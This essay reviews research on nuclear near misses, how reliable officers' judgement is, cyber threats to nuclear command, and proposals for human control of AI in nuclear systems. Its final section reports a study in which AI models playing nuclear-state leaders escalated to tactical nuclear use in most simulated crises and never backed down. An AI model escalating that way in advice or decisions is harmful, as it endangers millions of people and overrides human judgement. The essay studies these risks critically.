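Noise is random variation between judgements of the same case. Two officers with the same training could look at the same screen and reach opposite conclusions. Petrov happened to be on duty, and if the result depended on who was ill that night, the system was very noisy. An organisation can measure noise with a "noise audit", in which many people judge the same case separately and an analyst compares their answers.

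Intuition can be accurate when someone has seen many similar cases and learned which signs matter. Unal and colleagues take this from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Petrov had plenty of experience with computer faults, but no officer has experience with real nuclear attacks. Messmer and colleagues stress that nuclear policy offers few chances to learn.

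It is very hard to say from past near uses whether anybody's instinct is reliable. Every known warning of a nuclear attack since 1945 has been false, so an officer who dismissed every warning without examining it would have a perfect record. To judge an officer's reliability, one would need to know how often he recognises real warnings as well as how often he dismisses false ones, and there is no historical data on responses to real warnings.

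Past near nuclear uses provide little evidence about how reliable human judgement is. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be false, later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, and somebody who tossed a coin would also have had an even chance of being right. Even 13 correct calls in a row would leave a lot of doubt, because an officer who is right only 80% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right.

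Petrov's decision has a better defence than instinct. If a real attack always sets off the warning, the chance that a given warning is real is roughly:

P(attack | warning) = P(attack) / [P(attack) + P(false alarm)]

Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000. Then a warning has only about a 1% chance of being real, so even an officer with no intuition should doubt it. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000, the same warning has a 50% chance of being real. The consequences of each mistake matter too, and a country that can rely on its submarines to retaliate has less to lose by waiting.

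Lewis and Pelopidas partly anticipate this objection. They credit "prudent judgment", which includes recognising what one doesn't know, and distinguish it from gut feeling. But they also suggest training officers to listen to their intuition. Their distinction better supports training officers to ask what else could have caused the signal.

### How close the incidents came

Experts disagree about whether these incidents were near misses. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war. The historian Simon Miles called his 2020 article on Able Archer "The War Scare that Wasn't".

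General Andrian Danilevich, who worked in the Soviet General Staff at the time, said that it never had a war scare in 1983. During NATO's Able Archer exercise that year, an East German spy inside the alliance reported that the exercise was not cover for an attack. Soviet forces did go on higher alert, but they could have done so as a precaution, without believing that an attack was coming. The case that Able Archer nearly caused a war is therefore weak, though the Soviet leaders' own records might change that.

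Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to give the argument a firmer structure. They describe 14 scenarios in which a nuclear war could start and list 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War. In their model, a state attacks when its inclination to use nuclear weapons crosses its threshold for using them. They apply this model to the submarine B-59. By some accounts, Savitsky crossed his threshold but Arkhipov did not. By others, neither man did, and the submarine was never close to firing.

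Baum and colleagues decline to estimate the probability of war, because they would first have to judge how close each incident came to it. A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that judgement. Their list has 59 incidents in about 72 years, excluding the Second World War, or roughly 0.8 a year. If one such incident in 100 leads to war, the yearly risk is about 0.8%. If one in 10,000 does, the risk is about 0.008%, and counting more incidents will not settle which figure is closer.

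Unal and colleagues write that the debate over which cases were close calls "is not pertinent" to their analysis, because they want to understand complexity in nuclear decisions. They are right for some purposes. Aviation investigators learn from a misheard instruction even if no aircraft nearly collided, and analysts can likewise learn from how the Norwegian letter went astray, however calm Yeltsin was.

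But some of the paper's claims depend on whether Soviet leaders feared an attack. It describes Able Archer as raising tensions so far that either side could easily have provoked a nuclear attack. It also treats Perroots's advice as a critical node, and a node is critical only if a different choice could have changed the outcome. If Soviet leaders never feared an attack, an American alert might have worried them without bringing war much closer. The debate doesn't affect whether faults can be found, but it is central to deciding which ones were dangerous and who deserves credit for avoiding war.

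### What might help

Unal and colleagues want duty officers to learn about their own biases and to practise critical thinking as well as using checklists. They also suggest mental rehearsal, which means imagining a crisis in detail before facing one. Their main evidence is the experience of the neurosurgeon Rahul Jandial, who prepares for operations this way. The idea is sensible and easy to try, but a surgeon operates often and soon learns whether he was right. Unal and colleagues cite no trial showing that such training makes duty officers more accurate.

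Unal and colleagues would also let officers report through several chains of command, so that one superior cannot bury important information. But their own cases complicate this. Perroots and his commander departed from standard procedure by not alerting their superiors to the Soviet move, and Unal and colleagues think that following procedure might have led to a dangerous stand-off. With more channels, the news would have been more likely to reach Washington. Lewis and Pelopidas found a similar conflict. They want more people involved in decisions, but Petrov may have helped by keeping an alarm from going further. Extra channels seem safest when they carry doubts and corrections as quickly as alarms.

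Another proposal is for nuclear-armed states to set up risk reduction centres with states that have no nuclear weapons, to exchange notices of rocket launches and clear up misunderstandings. The Norwegian case supports this, though a centre would help only if the Russian side passed the notice to its radar crews. Communication lines can also fail in a crisis. The United States could not get through to China on their hotline after it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001.

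Messmer and colleagues consulted 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries and developed a longer list of measures from behavioural science. For overconfidence, they recommend "premortems", in which planners imagine that a plan has failed and explain why, and calibration exercises, which compare how sure people are with how often they are right. For miscommunication, they suggest practising seeing a crisis from the other side's perspective.

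They propose using receiver operating characteristic curves to reduce errors. These curves show how many more false alarms an officer or a sensor produces when set to catch more real attacks. The Petrov story lacks this measurement, but obtaining it would require simulated attacks, so the result would be only as good as the simulation.

The evidence cited for behavioural measures comes largely from other fields. When Britain began enrolling workers in pension schemes by default, for instance, many more people saved. This is good evidence that small changes in procedure can alter behaviour, but we can infer little from it about how a general with ten minutes to decide would act. Some of the former officials also said that senior people, who would make the final decision, resist training because they think they don't need it.

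Governments had adopted some related measures before either paper appeared. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up risk reduction centres, and by 2022 NATO was announcing all its exercises in advance. Russia and Norway still had no such centre in 2022. It is unclear whether any nuclear-armed state had adopted the newer training and reporting proposals by 2026. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, because armed forces rarely publish how they train the officers who watch for missiles.

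## How cyber and AI technologies add to the uncertainty

The officers who watch for missiles and the leaders they report to depend on computers. In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Unal and Lewis (2018) ask what might happen if someone had tampered with those computers. They argue that digital technology makes existing dangers worse, partly because it gives leaders in a crisis another reason to doubt their information, though they do not claim that hacking is the main nuclear danger.

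### Old systems with new parts

Engineers designed the first nuclear weapons systems when computers were new, and they gave little thought to hackers. Governments have since added digital parts to nuclear command and control (the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which they order, release or withhold nuclear weapons). Each new part gives an intruder another possible way into the system. Unal and Lewis list 13 areas that an intruder might target, including the weather data that planners use and the links between command centres.

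Supply chains are one of their main concerns. Private companies do much of the nuclear weapons work in the United States and Britain, and most countries buy computer chips on the world market. Somebody could therefore tamper with a component long before the armed forces install it. Even a country as closed as North Korea depends on foreign suppliers. Investigators who examined the debris of one of its rockets from 2012 found parts from Britain, the United States and South Korea.

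Armed forces often keep sensitive computers off the internet, a precaution called an air gap. Unal and Lewis think governments trust air gaps too much. The Stuxnet program, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, reached air-gapped computers on a thumb drive. A submarine's systems are hard to reach while it is submerged, but they could be infected when it comes into port for maintenance.

Unal and Lewis have less evidence about nuclear weapons themselves. They acknowledge that most of their information is American, and some of their cases are press reports about conventional weapons. They call the likelihood of attempted attacks "relatively high and increasing", but write that the probabilities are hard to quantify. Attempting an attack is also much easier than succeeding. In *Cyber Armageddon*, a short magazine article, Unal (2018) wrote that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would take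 "extraordinary state-level capabilities".

### False information, lost contact and doubtful weapons

False information could convince a leader that an attack is coming, or hide a real one. The usual protection is to require a warning from two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000, that a real attack always triggers both sensors, and that each gives a false alarm one time in 100. If their errors are independent, a warning from both has about a 91% chance of being real. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that an intruder has planted the same false attack in both, that chance falls to about 48%. In practice, nobody would know the probability of such an intrusion.

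Communication can also fail, so a leader who understands the situation perfectly may still be unable to reach the forces. Unal and Lewis recommend keeping analogue communication routes alongside digital ones. Some precautions create new risks. For example, an American submarine that receives a launch order at an unexpected time must surface to validate it, which protects against a forged order but can reveal the submarine's position.

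A government may also doubt that its own weapons will work. Malicious software can stay inactive until a launch order triggers it, so peacetime tests might not detect it. A bigger arsenal does not solve this problem if all the missiles share the same flaw. If ten missiles each have a 90% chance of working and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that a single hidden flaw disables every missile, the chance that all ten fail is at least 5%. Allies who rely on those missiles for protection would have reason to worry too.

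### How suspicion changes a crisis

Leaders who suspect a cyber intrusion may change their behaviour even if they never find an intruder. If they suspect that somebody is forging alarms, they have good reason to wait. But an intruder who can forge an alarm may also be able to suppress one, so the absence of an alarm becomes less reassuring too. And leaders who fear that their missiles will soon stop responding to commands may want to fire them while they can.

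In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that the last reaction is strictly rational. He argues that a leader whose military position is getting worse should be keener to negotiate, since firing would bring retaliation. Discovering a hack could therefore calm a crisis, but the side that backed down would then repair its systems and might be more stubborn in the next one.

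Spying can cause similar trouble. A government might enter a rival's network only to gather information, perhaps to reassure itself that the rival's deterrent is in order. The rival cannot easily tell this from preparation for an attack, because both begin with the same kind of break-in.

Lindsay worries most about an attack that the victim does not suspect. A country shows off its missiles to deter, but it has to keep a successful hack secret, because a victim who learned of it would repair the damage. The two sides then enter a crisis with very different ideas of who would win.

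Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100 points, and each expects to lose 20 points by fighting, whoever wins. If both think A has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 30 points from war (50 minus 20), so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 30 and 70 points. Then A secretly disables B's command system and believes its chance of winning has risen to 95%. A now expects 75 points from war, but B doesn't know about the hack and will still concede no more than 70, so they can't agree on a deal even though both are thinking clearly.

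A nuclear war would normally do far more damage than any territory is worth, so this can happen only if A believes it has removed nearly all of B's ability to retaliate. That would be extremely difficult. Stuxnet took years of preparation, and Lindsay expects a nuclear command system to be a harder target. He thinks the most dangerous pairing is a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences against a stronger state that is good at hacking, such as North Korea against the United States. He doubts that terrorists or criminals could manage such an operation.

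Lindsay describes 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and rates only four as plausible. He calls all of them very unlikely, and concludes that together they may make nuclear war "slightly more likely". This is also a judgement rather than a measurement. Like Unal and Lewis, he thinks cyber operations increase the risk, but his findings give little support to the view that hacking has transformed the danger.

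### Better warning or simpler machines

Digital technology can also make accidents less likely. Lindsay notes that more sensors and better analysis can help officers tell real attacks from false alarms, and that better authentication makes orders harder to forge. In the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995, a system that automatically compared radar tracks with announced launches might have ended the alarm within moments.

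Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, look at five decisions in an escalating war, from sending a nuclear signal to launching an all-out attack. They find that new technologies could give a leader a better or worse picture of events, more or less time to deliberate, and more or less control over forces. The same combination of tools might encourage restraint in one scenario and nuclear use in another. Some tools would also be destroyed or used up early in the fighting, so a leader could get used to excellent information and then lose it just before the hardest decision.

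The safety engineer Nancy Leveson wants designers to use less technology. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she argues that conservative engineering is the main reason false alarms never led to disaster. Her best example is the bomb itself, whose designers used simple mechanical devices to prevent an accidental explosion and kept software out. She mentions the 1960s accidents at Palomares and Thule, in which American bombers crashed with nuclear weapons on board without causing a nuclear explosion.

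The argument is weaker for early warning, which has depended on computers for decades. Computers raised the false alarms of 1980 and 1983, and cross-checks and sceptical officers played a large part in catching them. Leveson writes of "a few" false alarms, while Lindsay writes of hundreds if not thousands, so they are presumably counting different things.

Leveson is more convincing about what happens when engineers connect reliable parts. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander after the landing legs unfolded and produced a brief, expected signal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The legs and the software had both worked as specified. Analysts who studied the American missile defence system found similar problems. Leveson gives a fictional version of one, in which a command to enable firing and a later command to cancel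 it travel on different channels and arrive in the wrong order.

Lewis would ban AI from nuclear command because she thinks nobody can show that it is trustworthy enough. But she accepts that designers can no longer keep software out of critical functions, so the practical choice is which software to allow. Engineers can test a rocket-tracking program against thousands of real launches, but they have no comparable way to test a program that estimates whether a rival government is about to attack.

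### What Lewis has said about AI

The 2018 paper discusses AI only briefly. Unal and Lewis wrote that AI could strengthen cyber defences but could also add complexity and risk. They worried that governments would one day delegate decisions to machines that learn from experience. They also warned of automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine's output without questioning it. Citing past cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, they argued that human judgement was vital.

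One of their examples, a Russian unmanned submarine that could launch ballistic missiles, was wrong. The weapon they meant, now called Poseidon, is a giant torpedo that carries its own warhead.

Lewis returned to AI in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a short comment written with Yasmin Afina (Afina and Lewis, 2023). They were responding to proposals for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. Nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, so inspectors can look for them. AI is mostly software with many uses, and Afina and Lewis thought it would be difficult or impossible to contain. They preferred staged releases and audits, as with new medicines, and an international body that would gather evidence as the UN's climate panel does.

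They also wrote in June 2023, several generations of AI models ago, that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI, and that fear of catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms already happening. They contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which they said had posed a "known, quantifiable existential risk" from early on. This is hard to reconcile with Lewis's view that nobody can predict when deterrence might fail, unless "quantifiable" refers to the harm and not to the probability.

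Afina and Lewis say that relying too heavily on AI in critical infrastructure could create serious weaknesses but would not be catastrophic for humanity. Their comment does not discuss AI in nuclear command and control, which would be the obvious exception, as Lewis's 2018 paper implies. She seems to have published little on that subject since.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people will make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Highfield's *AI can't be trusted with nuclear weapons* recounts that in 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, said the United States had made this commitment and Britain and France had made similar ones. Dean called on China and Russia to join them. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision.

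The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded that states keep human control and oversight of these systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. In committee, 118 states voted for the draft, nine voted against it and 44 abstained. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that the nuclear weapons states all either opposed the resolution or abstained.

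Washington, London and Paris voted against the resolution, which goes further than their earlier pledges. Those pledges concern the decision to use a weapon, while the resolution covers whole systems for command, control and communications. The United States also dislikes international AI rules. Its delegation had objected that a broader resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links both votes to that outlook.

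The countries committed to the nuclear ban treaty, whose scientific advisory group Lewis co-chairs, made a similar appeal at a UN conference on 4 December 2026. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Even if all nine made the promise, outsiders would have trouble checking it, for the reason Afina and Lewis gave about AI in general. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't see from outside what software a command centre uses.

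### A human who depends on the machine

States may mean different things by human control. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five nuclear-armed permanent members of the UN Security Council, found support for keeping humans in the loop but possible differences over what that requires. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of slides for a Pugwash conference, Lin (2025) asks how to define "in the loop" and how the president would be informed. He lists monitoring, planning and the decision itself as parts of nuclear command. A government could use AI for the first two and still truthfully say that the president decides.

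In 1983 Stanislav Petrov could weigh the satellite warning against other evidence. If an AI system had instead combined all the data and shown him only "attack, 97% confidence", he would still have been in the loop, but he would have had much less information with which to question the warning.

Automation bias makes this worse. If a machine raises 1,000 false alarms and the human in the loop is an officer with independent information who catches 90% of them, 100 get through. If the officer has learned to trust the machine and catches only 10%, 900 get through.

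Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes a case from conventional warfare in which American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, although human operators were involved. It also identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge for AI in nuclear decisions. A model can be trained on years of ordinary radar tracks and troop movements, but in a crisis a frightened rival may move its forces in unfamiliar ways. The training data would include few such cases and no examples of a real nuclear attack.

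A leader might also ask an AI model what to do. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Full-scale strategic attacks were rare, but no model chose to give way, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

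The deadline result is worrying, because leaders may have only minutes to make a real nuclear decision. But 21 games is a small sample, the states were fictional, and newer models have since replaced these three. The models also played the leaders, not their advisers. The experiment does not show what a president would do with such a model as an adviser, or whether the model would give the same advice if it had reason to think the crisis was real.
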